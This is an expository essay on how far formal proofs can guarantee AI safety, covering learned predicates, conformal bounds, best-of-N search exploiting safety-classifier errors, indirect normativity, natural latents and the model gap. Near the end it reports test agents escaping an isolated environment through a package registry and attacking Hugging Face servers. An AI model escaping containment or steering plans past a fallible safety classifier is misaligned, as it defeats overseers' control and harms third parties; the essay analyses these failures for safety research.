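Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data from the controller, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two don't make the same mistakes. If both overlook stop signs with stickers, the proof succeeds even though the car doesn't stop. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference detectors. This would be like a regulator choosing braking values for the safe following distance, except that nobody could tell what the detector leaves out by reading it.

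Their experiments tested a simpler rule instead of the braking rule: if a detector for one class, such as a particular traffic sign, recognizes an image, then a general classifier assigns it to the same class. They also tested whether a classifier is confident about familiar-looking images, and whether two differently built networks give nearly the same outputs. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels.

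Of 2,200 tasks, only 50 ended in a proof, all for the simpler rule about traffic signs. Nearly all the others produced counterexamples. Xie and colleagues hadn't trained the networks to satisfy the rules, and they suspect that the low resolution of the traffic signs made the 50 proofs possible.

The counterexamples were still useful. A solver that may choose any image usually finds random noise, which no camera will record. Xie and colleagues added an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so they restricted the property to images that it reconstructed well. The counterexamples then looked like handwritten digits. But this adds a second learned predicate, for "an image of the usual kind", which can also be wrong.

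The method does not yet scale to networks of practical size. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) found that approaches based on solvers such as Marabou don't work on large networks or detailed inputs.

### Concepts from vision-language models

Vision-language models are trained on huge numbers of captioned images, so they can provide a predicate for almost any phrase without a separate detector having to be trained for each concept. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses one called CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Its specifications compare how well an image matches different concepts. For example, if a classifier labels an image "truck", the image should match "wheels" better than "ears".

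To keep the proofs manageable, Mangal and colleagues started from the classifier's internal description of an image rather than from its pixels. They translated this description into CLIP's representation with a simple formula and checked the rule for whole ranges of such descriptions. The solver took at most a few seconds per rule. They acknowledge that the proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts, which they tested separately on labelled photographs.

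The translation can also carry over the classifier's mistakes. In one photograph, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognized the plane in the photograph itself, but the translated description indicated a ship. In such a case, the concepts meant to check the classifier contain the same error. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that CLIP's own scores also don't reliably distinguish images that contain a concept from images merely associated with it. A truck may therefore match "wheels" even when a wall hides its wheels.

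Two proposals use vision-language models to supply facts to a logical program. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), the model labels regions of a robot's map so that the robot can follow navigation rules that people have expressed in words. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses a solver to check whether the diagnosis in a medical scan report follows from the report's findings, under rules that a language model drafted and clinicians corrected. This catches diagnoses that the findings don't support. But if the model reports fluid around a lung where there is none, a diagnosis based on that false finding can still pass the check.

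There is reason to distrust the perception step. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six openly available vision-language models on driving scenes and found that they made confident decisions even without the image. The models relied heavily on common patterns in the language they were trained on, and their good benchmark scores hid this. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, therefore want perception components to pass on the supporting evidence, a measure of uncertainty and the conditions in which the label is reliable, along with a label such as "pedestrian". They also want "unknown" to be a possible answer.

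### What 99 measurements can guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a network's past errors into a limit on its next one. It requires no knowledge of how the network works. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in robots and vehicles. Suppose a robot's camera estimates the positions of objects, and its builders want a limit that holds 95 per cent of the time:

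1. They collect 99 calibration cases, which played no part in training and for which they know the true position.
2. They measure the camera's error in each case and sort the errors by size.
3. They take the 95th smallest error, say 0.3 metres, as the limit for the next case.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the limit.

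A proof can then use this limit as an assumption. If the robot stops within 0.3 metres of the camera's estimate of an object's position, and that estimate is off by at most 0.3 metres, then the robot is within 0.6 metres of the object. The proof establishes this conditional statement, and the calibration gives a 95 per cent chance that the camera's error is within the limit.

The method can also set the threshold for a learned predicate. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts by example images. A vision network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the concept applies to a new image if its numbers are close enough to those of an example. In one recording, the distance from "object not grasped" rose from 0.327 to 0.427 and crossed the threshold of 0.409 in the frame where a robot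 picked up the object.

In a simulated driving task, a system detected 83 per cent of real arrivals at a goal when its threshold was chosen for the best overall balance, and 93 per cent with a conformal threshold. However, the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 per cent. This trade-off is reasonable when a missed event is worse than a false alarm. But the system only monitors a run as it happens, and doesn't prove anything about other runs.

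A conformal guarantee needs many calibration cases when failures must be rare: at least 19 for 95 per cent coverage, 9,999 for 99.99 per cent, and about a billion for a failure rate of one in a billion.

The 95 per cent guarantee is also an average, as Lindemann and colleagues emphasize. If one case in ten occurs at night, the camera could stay within the limit in 98 per cent of daytime cases and only 68 per cent of night-time ones, and the overall figure would still be 95 per cent. The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true figure for a particular camera usually lies between 90 and 99 per cent.

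Most importantly, the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering the cases wouldn't change the probability of any sequence of them. This assumption fails when a robot moves to a darker warehouse or an AI chooses its own cases.

### Choosing among a million unsafe plans

Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 unsafe delivery plans as safe. An AI generates a million safe plans, all of which pass, and a million unsafe ones, of which about 100 pass. A plan drawn at random from those that pass has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe.

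But the AI chooses the fastest plan that passes rather than a random one, just as the earlier program looked for cheap feathered flying things. Plans that skip a precaution are often faster. Suppose that 5 per cent of the unsafe plans are faster than every safe one, and that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to speed. Then about five of the 100 unsafe plans that passed are faster than every safe plan, and the chance that there is at least one is over 99 per cent. The AI will almost certainly choose an unsafe plan, even though the classifier's error rate is exactly what its makers promised.

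The error rate can be misleading even when the AI isn't searching for the fastest plan. If safe plans are hard to find and the AI generates only 100 of them along with the million unsafe ones, half of the plans that pass are unsafe.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this problem for language models that generate many answers, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the one with the highest score. In their simplest example, there is one safe answer and one unsafe answer. The unsafe one passes the filter, has the higher score and turns up with a small probability ε. After *N* attempts, the chance of returning it is

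1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.01 per cent for one attempt, 63 per cent for 10,000 attempts and over 99.99 per cent for 100,000. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance can approach certainty however small the average errors of the safety model and the scoring model are. The effect of more searching depends on which kind of answer dominates among the very highest scores, and if safe answers do, it makes the result safer.

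The winner's score is misleading too. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with showing in 2006 that estimates of chosen options are too high on average, a bias called the optimizer's curse. This happens because an option is more likely to win if its estimate is too high. Similarly, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes an imperfect check, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. If a check mistakenly passes one unsafe plan in 10,000, we would expect about one pass in 10,000 attempts even if every plan was unsafe.

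*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that software tests and model judges sometimes accept wrong answers. A language model that searches for formal proofs avoids this problem if the proof checker is sound. A learned predicate in the specification brings the problem back, even with a perfect checker. The AI can supply a valid proof that its plan satisfies the specification even though the plan is one of the 100 that the classifier got wrong.

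Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't help here, because a plan chosen by a search isn't exchangeable with the calibration plans. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the method to cases where a model uses its own predictions to propose new inputs, such as proteins. These corrections depend on knowing how the search favours some inputs over others, which is realistic for a fixed laboratory procedure but much less so for an AI that devises its own search method.

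### Abstaining, adding classifiers and limiting the search

A classifier can abstain on plans for which its confidence is low, and the AI can discard those plans or send them to a person. Suppose this reduces the error rate to one in a million. On average, one of the million unsafe plans then passes, and the chance that it beats every safe plan is about 5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but it disappears if the AI searches through 100 million unsafe plans. Establishing such a low error rate would also take millions of labelled unsafe plans.

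Abstention also complicates statistical guarantees. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains that choosing which cases to answer can destroy exchangeability, and proves that exchangeability still holds if the selection rule treats calibration cases and new cases alike. *KMM-CP* (2026) instead restricts its guarantee to regions that the calibration data cover well. Neither guarantee covers the cases left out, and a classifier that is confidently wrong won't abstain.

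Requiring several classifiers to approve a plan is less effective when they make the same mistakes, as they often do. If their mistakes were independent, two classifiers with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would both approve only one unsafe plan in 100 million. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models. If a third of the 100 unsafe plans also passed a second classifier, the chance that one of them beat every safe plan would still be about 80 per cent.

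Taking a majority vote among judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a single judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, while a majority of several judges accepts 96 and 39 per cent. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 75 to 71 per cent. Iyengar proves that this happens whenever voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Iyengar also found the effect with real judges on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions. Picking the most convenient of several guarantees is also risky. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) points out that if several methods each produce a list of possible answers with a valid guarantee, always using the shortest list generally invalidates the guarantee.

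Limiting the search addresses the cause more directly. In the example with a million safe plans, the AI could choose at random from the fastest 1 per cent of the plans that pass. That group contains about 10,000 plans, of which at most 100 are unsafe, so the risk is at most about 1 per cent, even if all the unsafe plans are among the fastest. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that if a procedure's choices stay close enough to a random draw from the answers that pass, the risk has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the number of attempts. But this limit depends on the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, which somebody has to estimate. The AI also usually has to accept a slower plan than the fastest one it found.

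A limit on the number of candidates also applies only to the plans that the AI submits to the classifier. A capable AI may consider and reject many plans in its reasoning before it submits one. Training an AI to produce plans that the classifier accepts is a search too, and it can make the AI propose misclassified plans much more often.

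## Pointing to human concepts instead of defining them

A classifier inside a specification learns people's judgements from labelled examples, and a strong search finds the cases it gets wrong. A formula could instead refer to the judgement itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this with defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The definition picks out exactly one number, though nobody can calculate it. "The verdict that this person would reach after thinking about the case for a century" might pick out a verdict in the same way, if someone could express "this person" and "thinking" mathematically.

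The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives its general form, in which the utility U(*w*) of a possible world *w* is how good the author would judge *w* to be "after an idealized process of reflection". This avoids having to define "good" separately, but it still requires definitions of the author and the process.

### One person and an unlimited computer

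Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution. The definition works as follows:

1. Researchers record a large amount of data about one person's brain. The formula defines H as the simplest mathematical model that explains the data, which an exhaustive search through all possible models would find.
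2. The formula defines T as a computer with unlimited speed and memory, which H operates through a terminal. A version of Python without memory limits would be exact enough.
3. H works with T for as long as necessary and finally enters a number between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is to make this number as high as possible.

The AI only has to reason about how this process would end, so nobody has to run it. The number can depend on the AI's behaviour because H can use T to simulate possible worlds, including the AI and its decisions, and enter a high number if the AI acts well in them. Christiano expects the person would first create pleasant surroundings and simulate some colleagues, then work out with them what the AI should do.

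Once the data exist, every part of this definition has an exact meaning. The definition assumes that H is really a model of the person, that the AI can find out enough about H's answer, and that H reflects well.

The first assumption could fail because a model that reproduces the recordings may behave differently from the person in an unfamiliar situation, such as using an unlimited computer, which nobody has ever done. Christiano later warned that some short programs that reproduce the data may describe whole universes, whose inhabitants could deliberately choose what comes after the recorded part to influence anyone who relies on such a formula. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that every simplification in the model is a hidden choice about ethics. For example, hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but it may also help them sympathize with others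 who suffer.

The second assumption matters because an AI can't aim at a number it knows nothing about. Christiano argues that the AI would know enough to avoid the obvious mistakes. If people can guess that H would disapprove of torture, an AI that reasons as well as they do can guess it too. A critic in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal, imagines replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The formula could still define H exactly, by a search for the data that match the code, but an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing about H from the formula. Christiano answers that the AI could watch people or ask them about H, but the critic doubts that it would know what to ask, since nobody has told it formally what "torture" means.

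The third assumption worried the other participants most. A person alone with unlimited power might go mad, put off the task forever or become absorbed in simulated pleasures. H would also quickly realize that the situation was hypothetical, and might then care more about hypothetical people than about real ones. A partly selfish person might direct the AI to serve the simulated copies. A typing error could also hang the terminal by starting a program that never ends. Christiano would let H run long calculations under a time limit, such as a million years, but H eventually needs to run some calculations without one.

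He agreed that nobody should run an AI with this goal. The goal's advantage is that people can argue about exact steps. The objection about the hash, for instance, is about a particular inference that the AI might be unable to make.

### Everyone's wishes, or one person's afternoon

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, refers to humanity as a whole. An AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up closer together. It would act only where these improved wishes agree. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* prefers Yudkowsky's proposal to Christiano's because it is more democratic and allows for moral progress.

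Almost none of the proposal is formal. To turn it into a specification, someone would have to define who counts as a person, what it means to extrapolate a wish and how much agreement is enough. The results could depend heavily on the order of the improvements. For example, a religious believer who first learned more history might end up with different wishes from one who first spent years in a closer community. The proposal also assumes that people's wishes would converge. If they didn't, the AI would have little to act on and wouldn't be useful, though it might be safe.

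Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), developed from 2022 onwards, is closer to Christiano's proposal, but it needs no brain scan. A computer generates a large file of random data, called the question. A person then works for a fixed period, perhaps a day, and saves a second file, called the answer. The formula refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained something else, such as "How should the AI choose its actions?"

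To make this exact, the formula covers all programs that could describe the universe and gives simpler ones more weight. In each one, it locates the question file, replaces its contents and runs the world forward until the answer file appears. The person is simulated as part of that world's physics, with a normal body and surroundings. An answer can also specify a new question for a further interval, so a long investigation can be spread over many ordinary working days and nobody has to spend centuries alone.

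Locating the files is difficult because a physical model contains particles or fields, not files, so the formula also needs a rule for reading data from them. With a complicated enough rule, one can read any file into almost any arrangement of matter, much as people can find a hidden message in any long book by choosing which letters to count. Leake therefore penalizes complicated rules, but it is hard to show that the simplest match is the real computer. The proposal also assumes that a program can describe the universe, that the person is honest and capable, and that small misunderstandings don't build up as one day's notes pass to the next.

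These definitions may be useful even though nobody can calculate them. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, needs a mathematical function for scoring a model's outputs and would accept "even a slow and impractical one". Indirect normativity is one of the few ways to write such a function for anything as broad as good behaviour. But a proof that an AI pursues the function would be only as reliable as the three assumptions behind it.

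### A goal about diamonds

A formula can also point to something in the world instead of to a person's judgement. Suppose an AI's model of the world treats atoms as the smallest things, and its goal is to increase the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, which is roughly what diamond consists of. The AI then learns that atoms have parts and adopts a better model containing only protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in the new model is labelled "carbon atom", so if the AI applies its old goal literally, it counts zero diamonds whatever it does.

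A chemist would readily call any nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, a carbon atom. But the new model also contains distinctions the old one lacked. Some carbon nuclei have six neutrons and others have eight, and the second kind is radioactive. The original goal didn't settle whether a radioactive diamond counts. A jeweller might want to exclude it, while someone making drill bits might not care.

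In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Defining the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings could avoid the crisis, since those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the world, and an AI with such a goal might manipulate its sensors instead.

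His own method is to find a translation φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U is the old goal, the new goal assigns each new state *s* the value U(φ(*s*)). A good translation lets each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the AI will see.

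In de Blanc's example, an AI believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs matched both ends correctly and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones:

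| New position | Old position it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (50 per cent) or 3 (50 per cent) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated goal is therefore to stand at position 5, as most people would expect. But if the original goal had been to stand at old position 2, the same translation would give new position 2 a value of 1 and new position 3 a value of about 0.5. Nothing in the original goal implies that the middle is half as good. Like the radioactive diamond, the middle is a case the goal never covered, but the method assigns it a value anyway.

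De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the AI keeps the same sensors and controls. It also ignores people's reasons for wanting the goal, which the jeweller would consider.

### Concepts that another model must also contain

A goal would be easier to carry over if its concepts were bound to reappear in any good model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is guaranteed. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them differently. A latent is a variable that someone doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what they observe. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

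- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). In other words, Λ accounts for everything that the two parts reveal about each other.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

For example, suppose someone secretly tosses a coin and then rolls two dice in separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, both dice are numbered 1 to 6, and if it lands tails, they are numbered 7 to 12. You can work out how the coin landed from either roll. Once you know that, seeing one roll doesn't help you predict the other. The result of the toss is therefore a natural latent.

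The theorem states that if Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, then it determines Alice's natural latent. The proof of the exact case is short. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if there is no uncertainty about it. Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Λ, even if Bob has never thought of a coin.

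Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he can use X₂ for the same reason. If every latent Bob could choose must determine Alice's, then X₁ alone must determine it, and so must X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two majorities differ in only about 2 per cent of cases, because they rarely differ unless the coin is nearly fair. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The bias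 satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent once the bias is known. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

Temperature is a more useful example. It appears in one of de Blanc's ontological crises, in which an AI that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one. Any small portion of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in distant portions are almost independent. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about those portions, and fully explains how they are related, must therefore nearly determine the temperature. The same argument probably applies to the crystal structure of a diamond, since either half of the stone is enough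 to identify it.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. People often replace a theory because its predictions were wrong, so the guarantee covers only what the old theory got right. Bob's latents also have to explain the whole relationship between the parts. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find it. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent.

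The theorem may not apply to concepts such as harm. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two doctors' reports on whether a treatment harmed a patient. Redundancy would require either report alone to determine almost completely whether the treatment did harm, but competing formal definitions of harm give different verdicts even when everyone agrees on the facts. One doctor's standard for harm is a better candidate. If that doctor judges 1,000 cases, the first 500 and the second 500 may both reveal nearly the same standard, just as two batches of flips of the same coin reveal nearly the same bias. The theorem might then help an AI identify what this doctor means by harm, though not what harm is.

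Wentworth and Lorell also wanted to show that the redundancy condition is less restrictive than it looks. They had earlier used a weaker kind of latent, called stochastic, which the observations needn't determine. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a temperature that determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Either sign reveals all that the other could about the temperature, but neither reveals the exact value. Either sign does nearly determine whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs, so one can use that as the latent instead. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a similar construction is always possible, with only a modest increase in the errors.

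They announced a proof in August 2025. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours. The original post now links to a new proof from August 2026. The translation theorem never depended on this conjecture. The flaw affected only the claim that stating the theorem for the stricter kind of latent loses no generality.

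### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI will probably share some human concepts, such as "electron", because they help to predict nature. He expects much larger differences for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For a person, how easy something is to understand depends on the effort it takes, so an AI without anything like effort may lack this concept. Human values are reflective because they refer to happiness, pain and control over one's own future. He thinks corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or switch off the AI, is reflective too. A robot built to reduce the amount of blue in the world would rely far less on reflective concepts, since colour is a fact about its surroundings.

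Wentworth replies that such concepts would be useful to an AI even if it didn't apply them to itself, because people are part of its environment and "easy for a human to understand" helps predict them. The doctor's standard is similar. It depends on the doctor's mind, but any observer can study it through the doctor's reports. Others add that to predict what people will say and do, an AI needs to represent both what they actually pursue and the ideals they describe but often fail to live up to.

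Language models are evidence for this reply, since they learned from human writing and can discuss effort, pain and kindness in detail. But a concept that an AI uses to predict people needn't guide what the AI does, just as an actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone. Wentworth and Yudkowsky both doubt that current training methods can reliably aim an AI at a chosen concept, even if the AI has already learned it.

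They disagree more about corrigibility. Yudkowsky explains it by asking how an error-prone AI would want an AI it was building to behave towards it. Although that question is highly reflective, Wentworth points out that the answer might be a plain list of behaviours, such as leaving the off switch alone and reporting side effects, that can be described without mentioning anyone's inner life. Such rules would be much easier to put into a specification, but nobody has shown that a short list captures the whole idea.

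### Must every fixed specification fail?

All these proposals fix a formula once and rely on it afterwards. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed specification of values becomes unreliable as an AI grows more capable and independent, for three reasons:

- Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose, as David Hume observed. Someone may pick an answer out of conviction, on a whim or by mistake, and the record looks the same.
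- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single scale can rank all outcomes correctly.
- A capable AI changes the world that its values were written for. "Consent" may have meant explicit approval, but an AI that users have come to trust like a friend could obtain approval that they would never otherwise have given.

Spizzirri calls the combination a trap because the usual remedy for each problem runs into another of the problems. For example, one can keep several values separate instead of adding them up, but the AI's activity may then change what those values mean.

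Hume's point counts against inferring values directly from behaviour. It is weaker against Christiano's formula, which uses brain data only to identify a person. The decision to follow that person's considered verdict is a moral choice that people make openly. Spizzirri anticipates this reply and answers that philosophers disagree about which procedure to trust, and that no data can settle the disagreement. That is true, but it applies equally to Spizzirri's alternative. This is an "open" specification that stays in contact with human moral discussion and can revise even its basic concepts, so somebody has to decide whose discussion counts.

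Berlin's point applies to goals that rank everything, such as the single number that H has to enter, but not to safety properties, which don't rank anything. An infusion pump can keep to a 10-milligram limit without anyone having to weigh liberty against equality. But an AI still needs some way to choose among the actions its rules permit.

The third reason is the strongest, and it extends Waismann's point about open texture, because the AI itself produces the unforeseen cases. This is a bigger problem for explicit definitions than for pointers. The phrase "the tallest person in the room" can refer to someone different as people come and go, even though its wording stays the same. Similarly, H could consider a form of manipulated consent that nobody had imagined when the formula was written, provided that H could learn about it by using T. But H starts from the opinions of one brain at one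 time, and Spizzirri notes that careful reasoning in a world without AI may lead to different conclusions from reasoning in a world that AI has transformed.

One remedy is to keep consulting a living person. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a program that asks its user for help with a random 1 per cent of questions and predicts the user's answer to the rest. The predictor can't predict which questions the user will see, so it can't be accurate on only those. If the user's views change over the years, the answers change too.

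However, an AI whose goal depends on living people can gain by influencing them, as in Spizzirri's example of consent. An AI can't influence H, because the formula gives it no way to send H messages. Letting a specification learn from people makes it easier to correct but harder to protect from manipulation. Spizzirri recognizes the danger of manipulation but expects people to notice when an AI's values develop badly, as they do with children. That comparison is not very reassuring, since parents start out far more capable than their children.

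The evidence so far is inconclusive. Spizzirri cites a 2025 finding that models given tools and more independence misbehave more often than ordinary tests would suggest. This shows that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new conditions. But all the models had fixed objectives, so the comparison can't show that an open specification would have done better. Spizzirri also concedes that the argument doesn't rule out every fixed specification, and considers fixed ones often adequate for limited tools under supervision.

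An open specification also creates a problem for anyone who wants proofs, because a theorem about one version of the wording doesn't cover later versions. A fixed rule could govern the revisions, for instance by requiring a majority of a named committee to approve each change. A machine could then prove that the AI never adopts a change without the required number of digital signatures. The proof would not show whether the members signed freely, which is a question about consent.

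## From the formal model to the physical world

The committee that approves changes to an AI's specification is also vulnerable to theft of its members' secret keys. In the proof, a member has signed if a certain number satisfies an equation involving that member's key. A thief with a copy of the key can produce such a number, and the theorem remains true. This is a case of the model gap, since the proof's model leaves out theft.

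### Can anyone prove anything about a machine?

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming an exact science, because one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer replied that this confuses algorithms with programs running on computers. An algorithm is a logical structure, so pure deduction can establish facts about it. But a running program causes physical events, and we can learn how physical things behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable, general method for guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

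In their letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They protested that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, since verification researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer answered that Hoare was no straw man. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but can't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but is never conclusive.

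Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports a more careful reply by Bevier, Smith and Young. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims to make very accurate predictions. A physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but the difference is small. Anyone who thinks this difference makes the mathematics useless would have to reject physics too.

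Barwise, a logician, largely agreed. A theorem about a model applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits it, and we usually need experience to find out how well it fits. He used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for mistaking a model for the thing it represents. The same issue came up when a reader pointed out that Barwise had left the words "in any given environment" out of the quotation from Hoare. Barwise replied that an environment could be either the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

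Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that program verification is impossible. If a specification is true of everything, one can prove in a single step that any real program satisfies it. But such a proof excludes no behaviour, so it doesn't help anyone who relies on the machine. Fetzer was right that deduction alone can't make us certain about a machine. How much this matters in practice depends on how well particular models fit the machines they describe, which people can investigate.

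### Four conditions for a safe deployment

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of safety depends on but can't establish. If all four hold, the deployed system is safe:

| Condition | What can happen if it fails | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It accepts something that isn't a proof | Every proof it checks |
| The theory is consistent | A false safety claim has a valid proof | Every proof in the theory |
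| The definitions are adequate | The theorem isn't about what people meant by "safe" | Every proof that uses them |
| The link between model and system is adequate | The model is safe but the real system isn't | Each deployment |

Many proofs can share a checker, a theory and a set of definitions, so people can examine these once and thoroughly. Definitions are harder to share in security than in mathematics, because two laboratories that agree on what a prime number is may mean different things by "escape". People have to examine the link between model and system again for every deployment. Two hospitals may run the same verified pump software with different valves, and replacing a valve can make the model inaccurate without changing the proof.

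Kang and Kim call this link a schema, which specifies the physical events that each symbol in the model stands for. Inside the formal system the schema is a definition, so no proof can show it is wrong. To check the schema, somebody has to compare the model with the real system.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents built on an unreleased model in an isolated environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped through the package registry, a service for downloading software and the only component with internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. In its tests, OpenAI had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof that represented the registry the same way would have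 been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

### Where the errors in verified systems lie

When its developers first verified it, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives the processor its instructions directly. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the kernel took about two and a half person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof shows that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. While comparing the code with a detailed design, the developers found 160 bugs. Testing and other methods had found only 16 of them. Andronick (2022) reports in *The seL4 Verification Journey* that the proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

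The original proof also relied on the C compiler. For some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, which removes that assumption. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain, including these:

- The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on one type of processor).
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
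- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which they could.

The Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false. One program may learn about another by measuring how long operations take. The model does not include such measurements, so the theorem covers only the channels in the model.

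In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed two flaws that also affected verified versions. One let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system. The other let one program overwrite a value that another had stored in the processor. Both lay in functions that the proof assumed to be correct, one managing the processor's cache and the other switching between programs. Klein and colleagues had named both assumptions in their original paper, so anyone looking for flaws knew where to look, but the cache flaw had been present in every earlier version.

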